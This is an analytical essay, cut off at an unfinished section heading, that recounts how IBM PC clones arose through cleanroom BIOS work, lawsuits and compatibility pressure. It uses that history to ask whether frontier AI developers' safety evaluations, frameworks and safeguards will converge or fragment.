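# IBM PC clones and the spread of AI safety practices: what the history of an open standard predicts

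## The IBM PC, its clones and the question about AI safety

International Business Machines (IBM) introduced the IBM Personal Computer, or IBM PC, a desktop computer, on August 12, 1981. Other companies soon began selling clones, which ran the IBM PC's software, accepted its add-on cards and generally cost less. By about 1986 the clones were outselling IBM's machines, and by the end of the decade most personal computers followed the same basic design, although no standards body had required it.

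The companies that build the most capable AI models have their own practices for testing them and limiting the harm they might do. These practices are new and differ between companies, and each company can see a fair amount of what its rivals are doing. The question is whether the practices will spread and settle into a common form, as the design of the PC did, or remain different.

### What IBM sold

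In 1980 the small computers of Atari, Radio Shack, Apple, Commodore and Texas Instruments mostly could not run one another's programs. IBM held about 40 percent of the world's computer market but had no small computer to sell, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), a history of the machine's launch. Its managers wanted a product within a year. An internal study had found that the parts alone, bought through IBM's usual channels, would cost more than the computer's planned price.

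So the team in Boca Raton, Florida, got the processor from Intel, disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and the main operating system from Microsoft. It also published the technical specifications so that outside firms could write programs and build accessories. In its press release, IBM (1981) offered the computer to businesses, schools and homes at prices starting at $1,565.

An operating system is the program that manages files and starts other programs. On the IBM PC it came on a disk. Nearly everyone used Microsoft's, which IBM sold as PC-DOS and Microsoft licensed to other manufacturers as MS-DOS.

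The BIOS (Basic Input/Output System) is a much smaller program stored in a chip. It checks the hardware when the PC is turned on and loads the operating system. After that it does simple jobs for other software, such as reading from a disk or putting text on the screen. According to the 2014 essay *Send in the Clones*, it was the only piece of the PC's software that IBM had written and owned.

The expansion bus is a set of shared wires that connects the processor to a row of slots inside the case. A card in one of these slots might add memory or drive a display, and it works as long as its maker followed the bus specification. Langlois and Robertson (1992), in *Networks and innovation in a modular system*, call a computer built this way a modular system because buyers can choose and combine its parts, unlike an appliance, which comes complete.

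When someone saved a letter, the word processor called the operating system to store a file. The operating system found free space on the disk and called the BIOS to write there. The BIOS then sent commands to the disk controller, which was on a card in one of the slots. Each of these handovers took place at an interface, an agreed point where two parts of a system meet. A clone maker had to reproduce the interfaces faithfully so that the word processor would run unchanged, whoever had made the components inside. Running MS-DOS was not enough. The Texas Instruments Professional ran MS-DOS but failed, in Langlois and Robertson's judgment, because the company refused to make it fully compatible.

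### From one machine to many

The Computer History Museum's exhibit page *Send in the Clones*, which shares the essay's title, identifies a Columbia Data Products machine as the first IBM PC clone. Columbia released it in mid-1982, less than a year after IBM launched the PC. Columbia's engineers wrote an equivalent BIOS without looking at IBM's code, a method known as cleanroom reverse engineering. Eagle Computer, another early cloner, copied IBM's BIOS, and IBM sued.

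Three former Texas Instruments executives founded Compaq in February 1982, and it began shipping a portable clone early in 1983. It sold 53,000 of them in the first year for $111 million. (A 1986 magazine report also gives $111 million, but the museum's figure is over $150 million.) More than 20 clones existed by March 1983. In the spring of 1984, two small companies, Phoenix Technologies and Award Software, each began licensing a legal, compatible BIOS to anyone who wanted one. A firm could then build a clone almost entirely from purchased components. Langlois and Robertson cite a 1986 estimate that final assembly added only $10 to the cost of the machine.

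As a result, prices fell. In July 1986, IBM cut its prices to dealers, its first strong response to the clones (Marcom, 1986, *IBM Cuts Prices of Personal Computers In Response to Inroads*, *Wall Street Journal*). The cut does not seem to have closed the price gap, since that December *The MS-DOS Invasion* (Halfhill, 1986) put an IBM PC with two disk drives at $1,595 and equivalent clones at as little as $600.

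A reasonable estimate is that the clones overtook IBM around 1986, but the exact date and the size of their lead are uncertain. *Send in the Clones* puts them well ahead by 1986 but gives no number, and published market shares differ. TechRadar's *A comprehensive history of the PC* has IBM falling from 76 percent in 1983 to 26 percent in 1986, while ITBusiness.ca gives IBM almost 45 percent in 1986, with Compaq second at 16.5 percent. Neither outlet says which market it measured. If both counted only IBM-compatible machines, 26 percent implies nearly three clones sold for every IBM PC, and 45 percent implies about 1.2. If the 45 percent is a share of all personal computers, including Apple's and Commodore's, the clones may not yet have been ahead.

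### Three kinds of AI safety practice

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. AI safety practices are what such a company does to find out whether a model could cause serious harm and to make that harm less likely. They include tools, policies and safeguards, which people tend to discuss together, though there is no reason to expect all three to spread in the same way.

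An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might ask the model several hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses, or tell it to break into a simulated company network. An evaluation framework is a software tool that runs these tests, records what the model did and scores the result. One example is Inspect, which the British government's AI Security Institute gives away. Any developer can download it and run the same code as everyone else.

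A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, is an early example. It sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. A rival could quickly copy the wording of such a policy without changing anything it does.

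*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a frontier AI safety policy. Four more joined later, and by 2025 twelve companies had published one.

Safeguards are protections in the AI product itself. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Outsiders can observe the refusal and try to get around it, but they do not see the training that produced it.

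In practice the three are connected. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), in 2025 developers tested several new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. A safety framework is supposed to govern that decision by specifying in advance which test results require which protections.

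Most of this was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. By August, the American advocacy group ARI (2026) counted three US states with statutes on safety frameworks. Safety practices are therefore becoming less voluntary, at least as far as the framework documents are concerned.

### What would count as spreading

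Diffusion here means that most developers adopt a practice in forms similar enough for outsiders to compare. Fragmentation means that developers follow practices so different that nobody can compare their results or commitments.

Both definitions depend on whether results can be compared, because a count of adopters can mislead. Suppose two developers each announce that their newest model poses no serious biological risk. One gave the model a written exam. The other had novices attempt a laboratory task with the model's help and measured how much better they did than novices without it. Both developers evaluated their models, but a reader of the two announcements cannot tell which model is more dangerous. The practice would be fragmented even if every developer had a testing team. If only three developers out of ten ran an identical test, their results would be comparable, but the practice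 would be too uncommon to count as diffused.

The safety frameworks show why the distinction is needed. Twenty companies had promised to publish one, and twelve have been published, which looks like a majority. Bengio and colleagues also count twelve, but their figure is for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. Neither count shows whether the frameworks contain similar commitments.

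The spread of a safety practice is also not good in itself, since every developer could run the same weak test in the same way. A single weak test would at least be easier to criticise than a dozen different ones.

### Why the PC is a tempting comparison

Industries often standardise by committee. Langlois and Robertson give the example of early American carmakers, whose suppliers built parts to each customer's specification, so the industry used more than 1,600 types of steel tubing and 800 kinds of lock washer. When suppliers failed in the panic of 1910, small carmakers could not easily switch to others. Over the following decade the Society of Automotive Engineers set common standards, which cut the tubing to 210 types and the lock washers to 16.

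The PC needed no such society because buyers wanted machines that ran the programs they already used, and programmers wrote for the machines that most people owned. Economists call this a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. Makers of incompatible computers went out of business, switched to IBM's design or retreated to niche markets.

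It would be very useful if AI safety practices could converge the same way. No single authority can impose common practices on developers in the United States, China and Europe, but convergence through imitation and commercial pressure would not require one.

No standards body backed the PC, but IBM's name gave it some authority, since IBM was by far the best-known name in computing. Martin Alpert, who switched a small Cleveland company to making PC add-ons, recalled that buyers "figured they couldn't go wrong because it was IBM". Langlois and Robertson, however, give most of the credit for the PC's success to its open design. They point out that other large firms, many with nearly IBM's prestige, failed in the same market. Digital Equipment Corporation, the second-largest computer maker, designed almost every part of its Professional desktop computer itself and lost about $900 million on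 its desktop machines.

IBM's famous name was probably not enough to make the PC a standard, but the history of the Altair suggests that openness was not enough either. The Altair, a hobbyist computer of 1975, also had open slots, a large library of software and clones within months. Enthusiasts predicted that its design would take over, but it never did. The PC had both openness and a famous name. AI has several leading developers but none with IBM's standing, so if the PC needed both, the comparison is weaker than it first appears.

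Incompatibility was also easier for customers to notice in PC clones than it is in AI safety practices. Someone whose clone would not run Lotus 1-2-3, the popular spreadsheet, found out the same day. For an AI company's customer, nothing stops working because the company scored its biological test differently from a competitor. The question is therefore which of the pressures that made clones match IBM's machine also act on evaluation tools, safety frameworks and safeguards, and whether something else, such as law, could substitute for the pressures that are missing.

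A quick web search found no published work comparing PC clones with AI safety practices, which is only weak evidence that none exists. There is related work on standards. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo notes that many parties, including data providers, model developers and deployers, increasingly build AI systems together, and argues that standards make this possible as well as serving as a safety tool.

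The LessWrong forum post *standardization hypothesis* is closer in spirit. It is about which AI practices would standardise and which would fragment, and its analogies are ISO 20022, a standard for financial messages, and MCP, a protocol for connecting AI models to other software. One of its forecasts is that AI providers would readily agree on a common way to disclose which model had handled a request, because disclosure wins trust, but would resist a common label for the reuse of customers' data, because the label would expose how they make money. This forecast is speculative and comes from a language model quoted in the post. The rest of the comparison has to draw on literatures that are seldom combined: the history of the PC, the economics of compatibility and the much newer record of what AI developers have published and done.

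## How the IBM PC was copied legally

A company that wanted to build a PC clone in 1982 needed components, an operating system and a BIOS. It could buy the components from IBM's suppliers and license the operating system from Microsoft. The BIOS was harder to get because IBM owned the copyright and did not want to share it.

### Parts and an operating system for sale

Intel sold the PC's processor, the 8088, to anyone who ordered it. Clone makers also had other suppliers, because large customers wanted more than one source and Intel had licensed other chipmakers to manufacture the same family of processors. *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023) lists Fujitsu, Mitsubishi, Harris and Advanced Micro Devices among them. The rest of the machine was just as easy to obtain. Columbia's clone used the same Intel processor as the IBM PC and the same disk controller chip, made by the Japanese company NEC,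 and it had eight expansion slots instead of IBM's five. Atari and Commodore had designed special chips for their computers, so a copier would have had to design equivalents.

*Send in the Clones* argues that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, did not foresee the clones when he kept the right to license MS-DOS to other companies. In that account, the first requests from Compaq and others surprised him, and he quickly agreed to licences that paid Microsoft better than IBM's did. After that, Microsoft benefited from every clone sold. Columbia got the MS-DOS source code, the version that programmers write and read, and adapted it to its own machine.

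Hackaday's *Clone Wars* points out that IBM had also published the complete source code of the BIOS, with helpful comments, in an appendix to the PC's technical reference manual. This was useful to people writing software or designing cards. Anyone who bought the manual could read the code, but copyright prohibited copying it. The manual was also a risk for clone makers, because a programmer who had read it would have trouble proving that a similar BIOS was his own work.

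### A disk read

Suppose a program needs the first sector of a floppy disk, a block of 512 bytes. It puts a few numbers into the processor's registers, which are small storage slots inside the chip, and then executes the instruction INT 13h. (The h marks a hexadecimal number, so 13h is 19.)

| Register | What the caller puts there | Value for the first sector in drive A |
|---|---|---|
| AH | the service it wants | 2, meaning "read" |
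| AL | how many sectors | 1 |
| CH | the track on the disk | 0 |
| CL | the sector on that track | 1 |
| DH | the side of the disk | 0 |
| DL | the drive | 0 |
| ES and BX | where in memory to put the data | any free address |

INT is short for interrupt. The processor pauses the program, looks up entry 13h in a table of addresses at the bottom of memory and jumps to the address it finds there. The BIOS filled in that table when the computer started, so the program can call the disk routine regardless of where it is in memory or who wrote it.

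When the routine finishes, the program resumes. If the read worked, the 512 bytes are in memory at the address the program gave, and a one-bit signal called the carry flag is 0. If the read failed, the carry flag is 1 and AH holds an error code, such as 4 if the drive could not find the sector.

The calling program does not depend on how the BIOS routine does its work. One BIOS might check the drive number before starting the motor and look up its error codes in a list, while another might check the number afterwards and work out the codes with a chain of comparisons. If both return the same bytes and the same flag, the word processor runs equally well on either.

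Some of the code has to be similar. To read a sector, any BIOS for the PC's disk controller must send that chip nine bytes in a fixed order, giving the command, the drive, the track and so on, because NEC designed the chip that way. Two programmers working independently would write much the same code for this step, which makes it difficult to tell copying from coincidence.

Some behaviour also could not be inferred from the table. IBM's routine did not wait for the drive's motor to reach full speed before reading, so the first attempt could fail on a good disk. IBM noted this in a comment in the listing and told programmers to retry three times. A clone's BIOS could wait for the motor instead, since a program prepared for retries would also work if the first attempt succeeded.

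A clone maker could check this without IBM's help by making the same call on an IBM PC and on its own machine and comparing the results. A company that wants to copy a rival's AI safety practice may not be able to make such a comparison, because much of the practice happens inside the rival company.

### Apple v. Franklin

Congress did not define computer programs in the Copyright Act until 1980, and when the first clones appeared, American courts had not settled whether copyright protected a program stored in a chip. They later settled it in a case about a different computer.

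Franklin Computer's Ace 1000 was a copy of the Apple II that cost about 25 percent less. Franklin had duplicated the programs in Apple's chips so completely that its version still contained the name of an Apple programmer. Apple sued in May 1982. Franklin admitted the copying, but argued that copyright did not protect code that existed only as ones and zeros in a chip, where no human could read it. It also argued that it had to copy the code to make a compatible computer, much as a spare part must have the shape of the part it replaces.

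The district court doubted that Apple's programs qualified for copyright and refused to stop Franklin's sales. On August 30, 1983, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed that decision. It held that copyright covers a program in machine-readable form, including one stored in a chip, and that operating systems qualify too. It left the lower court to decide whether Apple's programs were among only a few possible ways of doing the same job, in which case Franklin might still have won. The two companies settled in January 1984, before the court had answered. (*Send in the Clones* describes a trial that Franklin won before the appeal, but the appeal was against the refusal of an injunction, and no trial had taken place.)

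IBM's disk routine would probably have passed that test, because there are many ways to write one. Copyright protects a particular expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so IBM could own its code for reading a disk sector, but other companies could write their own code to do the same thing.

Under the settlement Franklin had to write its own programs, and its new machines ran less Apple software than the old ones. Programmers had used nearly everything in Apple's chips, including undocumented bugs and quirks, and even a routine that took slightly longer than Apple's could cause trouble. VTech made a legal Apple II clone that sold well, the Laser 128, but few others managed it. The PC tolerated such differences better, which *Send in the Clones* attributes to IBM's emphasis on modularity and future expansion. A cleanroom could therefore make a copy legal, but how well the copy worked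 also depended on how programs used the original machine.

### How a cleanroom works

After the Franklin ruling, the lawyer David Grais explained the legally safe way to copy a program on the television programme *Computer Chronicles*. One person writes a specification of what the program should do. Another person, who has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification.

For the disk routine, the first team reads IBM's listing and writes down everything a calling program could detect: the registers, the error codes, the memory locations where other programs look for the drive's status, and the oddity about the motor. The specification must not contain IBM's instructions or comments. It should also avoid describing IBM's routine step by step, because a programmer who followed such a description closely might reproduce IBM's code without seeing it. A lawyer then checks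 the specification for anything that belongs to IBM.

The second team works from the specification and can also use the chipmakers' public data sheets, which explain details like the nine bytes. Phoenix gave this job to a programmer who had worked with a Texas Instruments processor and had no experience with Intel's. If the new routine fails a test, the programmer can send the first team a written question. The first team answers by improving the specification and never shows him the code.

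Both teams keep records of all this. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), guidance drafted by American specialists in trade secret law, suggests a written protocol, a list of who is on each side, signed promises to follow the rules and a person to monitor what reaches the programmers. IBM had printed its BIOS in a manual, so secrecy was not the issue, but the records serve the same purpose in a copyright case. The owner of the original will point to places where the two programs look alike, and the records are evidence that the resemblance does not come from copying. The Sedona Conference warns, however, that a company could follow all its recommendations and still have an ineffective clean room.

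The cleanroom procedure works against a copyright claim because copyright forbids only copying. A programmer who independently writes the same lines of code as IBM has not infringed its copyright. A patent, however, applies even to someone who came up with the same invention independently. If IBM had held a patent on its way of reading a disk, a cleanroom BIOS that read disks the same way would have infringed it, even with complete records showing that nobody had copied IBM's code.

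A cleanroom was enough only where no patents blocked copying. According to Hackaday, IBM did nothing to protect the PC's expansion bus, whereas Apple had patents on key parts of its computer. A clone maker could copy the bus from IBM's published specification and take legal precautions only for the BIOS.

### Four early clone makers

Columbia Data Products began work on its clone almost as soon as IBM released the PC, and dropped another computer it was developing. It showed the clone, priced at $2,995, at a trade fair in Houston in June 1982. Copying the hardware was fairly easy, but the BIOS took a lot of trial and error because Columbia had to test it against so many other companies' cards and programs.

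According to Hackaday, Columbia's machines had a reputation for compatibility problems. They seem to have been better regarded at the time, since the research firm Future Computing put them in its highest compatibility class, along with Compaq's, in May 1983. Columbia's sales rose from $9.4 million in 1982 to $56.2 million in 1983. The company filed for bankruptcy in May 1985, less than a year after IBM and other companies cut their prices.

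Compaq, by contrast, derived its specification from existing applications. According to *Send in the Clones*, it assigned fifteen programmers to the BIOS and barred anyone at all familiar with IBM's. The team did not rely on IBM's published description, in case it contained accidental or deliberate mistakes. They took the thirty biggest applications on the market one at a time, looked at every call each one made to the BIOS, and found by experiment what response the program needed. Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator caused the most trouble.

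This was slower than reading the manual, but nobody on the project had to read IBM's code. However, a program outside the thirty might make a call that nobody had examined. J. Steven Flannigan, who led the project, thought the work suited older engineers, because a 20-year-old would want "to satisfy his ego by 'improving' on IBM".

According to Hackaday, Compaq's BIOS reportedly cost $1 million. Both accounts were written decades after the events, so their round numbers deserve some caution. Neither makes clear whether Compaq also had a separate team writing specifications, as Phoenix did. The lower figure for Compaq's first-year sales, $111 million, is probably more accurate because it was in print by 1986.

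Corona, like Eagle, copied IBM's code. *Send in the Clones* dates IBM's lawsuits to early 1984 and says that both companies gave in at once and withdrew from the market. According to the Computer History Museum's *Eagle personal computer* page, Eagle stopped production as part of the settlement and wrote its own BIOS to replace IBM's. Corona also replaced its BIOS, so the withdrawals were apparently temporary. The museum's page seems to suggest that IBM sued soon after Eagle's launch in 1982, but the magazine *InfoWorld* reported IBM's victories on February 27, 1984, which fits the later date. By then, the Franklin ruling supported IBM's case.

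IBM's lawsuits showed other companies that they could not just copy the BIOS chip. The trade news service Tech Monitor later wrote that IBM's lawyers had driven most of the first clone makers into bankruptcy, which is probably an exaggeration. Columbia had a legal BIOS and went bankrupt anyway, and Eagle was struggling with the same price cuts in the summer of 1984.

### A legal BIOS for anyone

Once Phoenix and Award were selling a finished BIOS, a new clone maker no longer had to run its own cleanroom or risk a lawsuit. Phoenix charged $290,000, and according to Hackaday the fee included insurance from The Hartford against copyright suits. The licence came to $290 per machine for a company that built 1,000 computers and less than $6 for one that built 50,000. In 1987 Phoenix switched to charging by the machine, which made it easier for small companies to start.

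Hewlett-Packard, Tandy and AT&T all bought the Phoenix BIOS. These large companies could presumably have written their own, so they were probably paying for legal safety and speed as much as for the program. Fear of IBM also helped sales abroad. Tech Monitor, citing a Japanese newspaper, reported that six companies in Japan, including NEC, Sharp and Canon, had signed up for the Phoenix BIOS and another four for Award's. Many brands of clone came to run one of a few BIOS programs, and those with the same BIOS had the same mistakes.

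Phoenix's BIOS was also under copyright. Tech Monitor reported that Phoenix won an injunction against Ultimate Business Systems, a Toronto company that had made and sold unauthorised copies. IBM eventually decided to license its own BIOS to anyone who wanted it and, according to Tech Monitor, chose Phoenix to sell the licences.

Hackaday also states that IBM sued Phoenix and lost because Phoenix could document that it had not copied, but this is probably wrong. The article gives no court or date, and a quick search found no record of such a case. Accounts of the 1989 case between NEC and Intel also call it the first American trial in which a court accepted a cleanroom argument, which it could not have been if Phoenix had already won on the same grounds. IBM's known BIOS disputes were with companies it accused of copying, and they ended in settlements. Phoenix's procedure may well have discouraged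 IBM from suing, in which case no judge ever examined it.

### NEC v. Intel

The 1989 case concerned code inside the PC's processor. The 8088 contains microcode, a program that breaks each instruction into smaller steps for the chip's circuits. In March 1984 NEC introduced the V20, which fitted the 8088's socket, ran the same software and was 5 to 30 percent faster. Intel told potential customers that the V20 infringed its copyright. NEC asked a federal court in California to rule that the chip did not infringe, and Intel countersued.

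NEC and Intel agreed that NEC's chips used Intel's instruction set, as the first judge recorded in the United States District Court's *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1986). Babbage notes that Intel did not claim a copyright in the instruction set. An instruction set is an interface, like the list of BIOS calls, and Intel wanted to protect its own way of carrying out the instructions. NEC also had a 1976 patent agreement with Intel that covered the hardware. Without it, new microcode might not have been enough to keep the V20 on sale. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), NEC argued that microcode was part of the hardware, so the patent licence covered it too.

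NEC had not used a cleanroom. Hiroaki Kaneko, who wrote most of NEC's microcode, had earlier extracted Intel's microcode from the chip and studied it. In the summer of 1986, after the trial, while the judge was considering his decision, NEC's American lawyers ordered replacement microcode in case NEC lost. They hired Gary Davidian, who had written microcode for the minicomputer company Data General and had never seen Intel's.

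Davidian worked at home from a specification, with a software emulator of the chip and a set of tests that his code had to pass. He regularly sent questions to NEC in Tokyo. Babbage reports that Davidian had six months to do the work, with a bonus for every day he finished early, and that he finished in 15 days. The code later needed small changes because the real chip did not behave exactly like the emulator.

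The new microcode resembled Intel's in places, and the resemblance was more useful to NEC than the code itself. If a programmer who had never seen Intel's work wrote similar passages, the similar passages in Kaneko's version did not prove that he had copied them. The hardware might leave only a few sensible ways to write them, just as the PC's disk controller dictates the order of its nine bytes. Davidian's work was something like an experimental control, since it gave an idea of how much resemblance to expect without copying.

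When the hearings ended, Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered Davidian's microcode very similar to Intel's and that Intel saw significant differences. Intel also pointed out that its microcode and NEC's contained similar errors. This was a good argument because hardware constraints can explain a shared method more easily than a shared mistake.

The ruling came in February 1989 from a second judge, William Gray. The first had withdrawn after it came to light that he owned $80 worth of Intel stock through an investment club. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, Gray (1989) held that microcode is a computer program and that copyright can protect it. NEC had objected that many of Intel's sequences were only a few obvious steps long. Gray replied that a poem or novel could also be divided into pieces that show little creativity. He said that having only a few ways to write the code was relevant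 to infringement, and that the accused copier had to prove there were so few. Davidian's microcode was well suited to proving this.

Gray ruled that NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright, and called the cleanroom microcode "compelling evidence". He also found that Intel had forfeited the copyright because some of its licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* attributes NEC's win to the forfeiture alone, but Tech Monitor and Babbage report both findings. Either finding would have been enough, so NEC would have won without the cleanroom evidence, even though it clearly persuaded the judge.

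Tech Monitor concluded that it was legal to make a chip that did the same job as Intel's, but that the maker would probably have to show that its engineers had no access to the original code. This was sensible advice, but stricter than the case required, since Kaneko had studied Intel's code and NEC still won. A cleanroom was the safest way to make a legal copy, but apparently not the only one. NEC kept selling chips with Kaneko's microcode and made only a small number with Davidian's.

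Even reading the code of unpublished programs remained legally risky. In April 1992, in Sega v. Accolade, a federal judge effectively outlawed disassembly, which means turning the code in a chip or cartridge back into instructions that a programmer can read. Accolade had disassembled the code in three Sega game cartridges to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. An appeals court partly reversed the decision that August, as Belgard reported in the newsletter *Microprocessor Report*. Companies that copied the PC's BIOS had been able to avoid this problem because IBM sold a manual that contained the code listing.

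## Why clones had to match IBM, and why IBM could not change the standard alone

A legal BIOS let a company sell a clone, but people would buy it only if it ran their programs. No laboratory or standards body certified clones, so dealers, reviewers and customers did their own testing, often with the same two programs.

### The Lotus and Flight Simulator test

A compatibility test is any check, formal or informal, that a product works with what buyers already use. For PC clones, the best-known test was whether they ran Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The two programs had given Compaq's engineers the most trouble, and according to *Send in the Clones*, they became a stress test outside Compaq too. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *The IBM PC* (Communications of the ACM, 2012) that running them was the working definition of the standard.

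Both programs were difficult for clones to run because they bypassed the BIOS to gain speed. A full screen of text on the IBM PC had 25 lines of 80 characters, or 2,000 characters. A program could use the BIOS to display each one, but then the processor had to run the BIOS routine 2,000 times to fill the screen. It was faster to write directly into the memory that the display card read. On IBM's colour card that memory began at address B8000h, and each character took two bytes, one for the character and one for its colour.

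A program that wrote directly to display memory depended on that memory's address. If a manufacturer moved the memory, perhaps to make room for better graphics, MS-DOS would still run, and so would any program that displayed text through the BIOS, because the manufacturer would have written its BIOS for the new address. But a spreadsheet that wrote its figures to the old address, B8000h, would leave the screen blank. Flight Simulator relied on the hardware even more heavily, since it started from its own disk without MS-DOS.

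A clone therefore had to match much more than the list of BIOS calls. It needed the same addresses, chips that behaved the same way, and often the same quirks. Haigh notes that manufacturers who advertised their machines as "100% compatible" copied even the quirks of IBM's hardware.

The test was easy to run and hard to dispute. A customer could take two disks to a shop and have an answer within minutes. Lotus and Microsoft sold the programs as ordinary products, not as tests, so a clone maker could not lobby for an easier version. The test measured similarity to IBM's machine rather than quality. A computer with better graphics failed if its graphics memory was at a different address, and copying one of IBM's design mistakes did not stop a computer from passing.

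### Computers that were nearly compatible

Compaq's founders considered writing their own operating system. They asked the big software publishers whether they would write programs for another incompatible machine. The answers were discouraging, so the founders decided to match the IBM PC. Texas Instruments, the company they had just left, made the opposite choice with its Professional computer. The British company Apricot and Digital Equipment also tried to improve their MS-DOS computers in ways that reduced compatibility. Haigh concludes that the market rejected them.

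Digital's main entry, the Professional series, was less like the IBM PC than any of these. According to Langlois and Robertson, its operating system was based on one for Digital's PDP-11 minicomputer and could run several programs at once. The computer won design awards but sold badly. Digital's loss of about $900 million covers all of its desktop machines, which also had other problems, so the loss can't be attributed to incompatibility alone.

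Some companies switched to IBM's standard in time. According to *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026), Eagle already made its own computers but saw that those designs had little future, and it became one of the first companies to build a fully compatible machine. Tandy and Kaypro also switched. Apple and Commodore kept their own designs and survived in smaller markets.

After about 1983, compatibility seems to have been nearly necessary for selling business computers in large numbers, but it was not enough. Columbia went bankrupt even though its clone was among the most compatible on the market. Some incompatible machines also had other disadvantages. Langlois and Robertson describe Xerox's 1981 computer, which ran an older operating system called CP/M, as too little too late, and Hewlett-Packard as slow to start.

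### A buyer's choice in numbers

A simple model shows how a better computer could lose. A buyer's net benefit from a computer is

a + b·n − p

where a is what the quality of the machine is worth to the buyer, n is the number of programs that run on it, b is the value of each program and p is the price. The buyer chooses the machine with the highest total. (The n could also stand for the number of other users, since a machine with more users attracts more programs.)

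The following numbers are invented, with each program worth $2 to the buyer:

| Computer | Quality (a) | Programs (n) | Value of programs (b·n) | Price (p) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM PC | $1,500 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| Clone | $1,500 | 1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Better but incompatible computer | $2,500 | 100 | $200 | $2,000 | $700 |

The incompatible computer is worth $1,000 more as a machine, but it loses to both others. To beat the clone, its maker would have to cut the price below $1,200 or attract more than 500 programs. Publishers would write the extra programs only if the machine sold well, and it would not sell well without them.

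The model overrates nearly compatible computers because it values every program equally. Suppose such a computer runs 900 of the 1,000 programs, costs $2,000 and has a quality worth $1,900. In the model, its net benefit is $1,700, which beats the clone. But if Lotus 1-2-3 alone accounts for $500 of the $2,000 that all the programs are worth together, the others are worth about $1.50 each. A machine that runs 900 of them but not Lotus then has a net benefit of about $1,250 and loses to the clone. This is probably why "nearly compatible" was such a poor selling point. The programs most likely to fail were the demanding ones that businesses bought computers to run.

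The model simplifies one from Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Their buyer gets r + v(y) − p, where r is the buyer's basic willingness to pay and v(y) is the value of a network of size y. Each addition to the network is worth less than the one before. This is more realistic than a fixed b, which exaggerates the advantage of a very large software library.

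Katz and Shapiro's y is also the size that buyers expect the network to reach. Someone buying a computer in 1982, for example, had to guess which programs would be available in 1985. If the IBM PC in the table had only 100 programs and buyers expected no more, its net benefit would be −$800, and the better computer would win easily. If they expected 1,000, they would buy the IBM PC, publishers would write for it and the expectation would come true. Katz and Shapiro suggest that IBM's reputation as a market leader may explain its rapid rise in personal computers.

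Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, two other economists, studied what happens when a new standard appears after many people have bought the old one. The first people to switch bear most of the burden, because for a while they can share programs or equipment with few others. An industry can therefore stay with an old standard even when people would be better off if everyone switched. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. They also described excess momentum, in which an industry switches too readily and strands owners of the old equipment.

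Network effects do not always produce a single winner. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) cites many cases of lasting incompatibility, including in operating systems, instant messaging and railway gauges. In the model, an incompatible product survives if some buyers value its quality highly or have little use for the programs it lacks. Apple had enough of these buyers to survive.

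Katz and Shapiro found that a company with a large network or a strong reputation tends to oppose compatibility, while a small company tends to favour it. The small company can make its products compatible anyway if it can copy the other's specifications without permission, but if patents prevent this, the large company has a veto. IBM had left the original PC open to copying by anyone who wrote a new BIOS, but it tried to regain the veto with its next range of computers.

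### The PS/2 and the Micro Channel

In April 1987 IBM replaced all its personal computers with a new range, the Personal System/2 (PS/2). The cheaper models kept the existing expansion bus, but the better ones had a new bus, the Micro Channel, which did not fit existing expansion cards.

IBM had a good technical reason to introduce a new bus. The original PC's bus carried 8 bits of data at a time. In 1984 IBM's PC AT widened it to 16 bits while still supporting the old cards. Intel's 80386 processor could handle 32 bits at a time, so the 16-bit bus slowed it down whenever it exchanged data with a card. According to *IBM's New Flavor*, an essay from the same website as *Send in the Clones*, most people expected IBM to widen the bus again and keep it compatible.

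The Micro Channel could carry 32 bits. The essay describes it as supporting only 32-bit cards, but IBM also used a 16-bit version in PS/2 models with the older 80286 processor. In the *New York Times* column *Introducing the First PS2 Clones*, Lewis (1988) compared the Micro Channel to an office building with wider hallways and more elevators. The Micro Channel coordinated data transfers better when many parts of the computer needed to send data at once. smoliva.blog's *Computer Chronicles Revisited 118* adds that this mattered most for networking and high-resolution graphics.

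But in 1988, few buyers needed any of this. Lewis expected demand to come from OS/2, a new operating system that could run several programs at once, and from computers with extra processors for graphics or calculation. Meanwhile, many AT-bus machines outperformed IBM's Micro Channel models, and no Micro Channel card was faster than the best AT-bus cards.

The new bus also seemed to add about 30 percent to the price. Tandy's first Micro Channel machine was to sell for $6,999 without a monitor, which suggests that a comparable AT-bus machine would have cost about $5,400. Customers would have paid about $1,600 more for an advantage that did not yet exist.

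The PS/2 still ran the old programs, so most of b·n in the model was unaffected. But the buyer lost the value of the old cards, which added memory, connected the computer to a network or did more specialised jobs. A marketing manager at Hewlett-Packard told the *Los Angeles Times* that customers were very concerned about giving up their investment in them. If a set of cards was worth $400 to a buyer, the Micro Channel's technical advantages had to be worth at least $2,000 to justify buying Tandy's machine.

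Dataquest's *PC Logic Chip Sets* (1989), a market research report, doubted that the cards mattered so much. Companies usually passed an old computer to another department with its cards still inside, so they had few spare cards to reuse. New computers also had many built-in features that once required a card. These reasonable objections suggest that the high price may have done more damage than the incompatibility, though we can't tell from the sales figures alone.

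### What IBM charged

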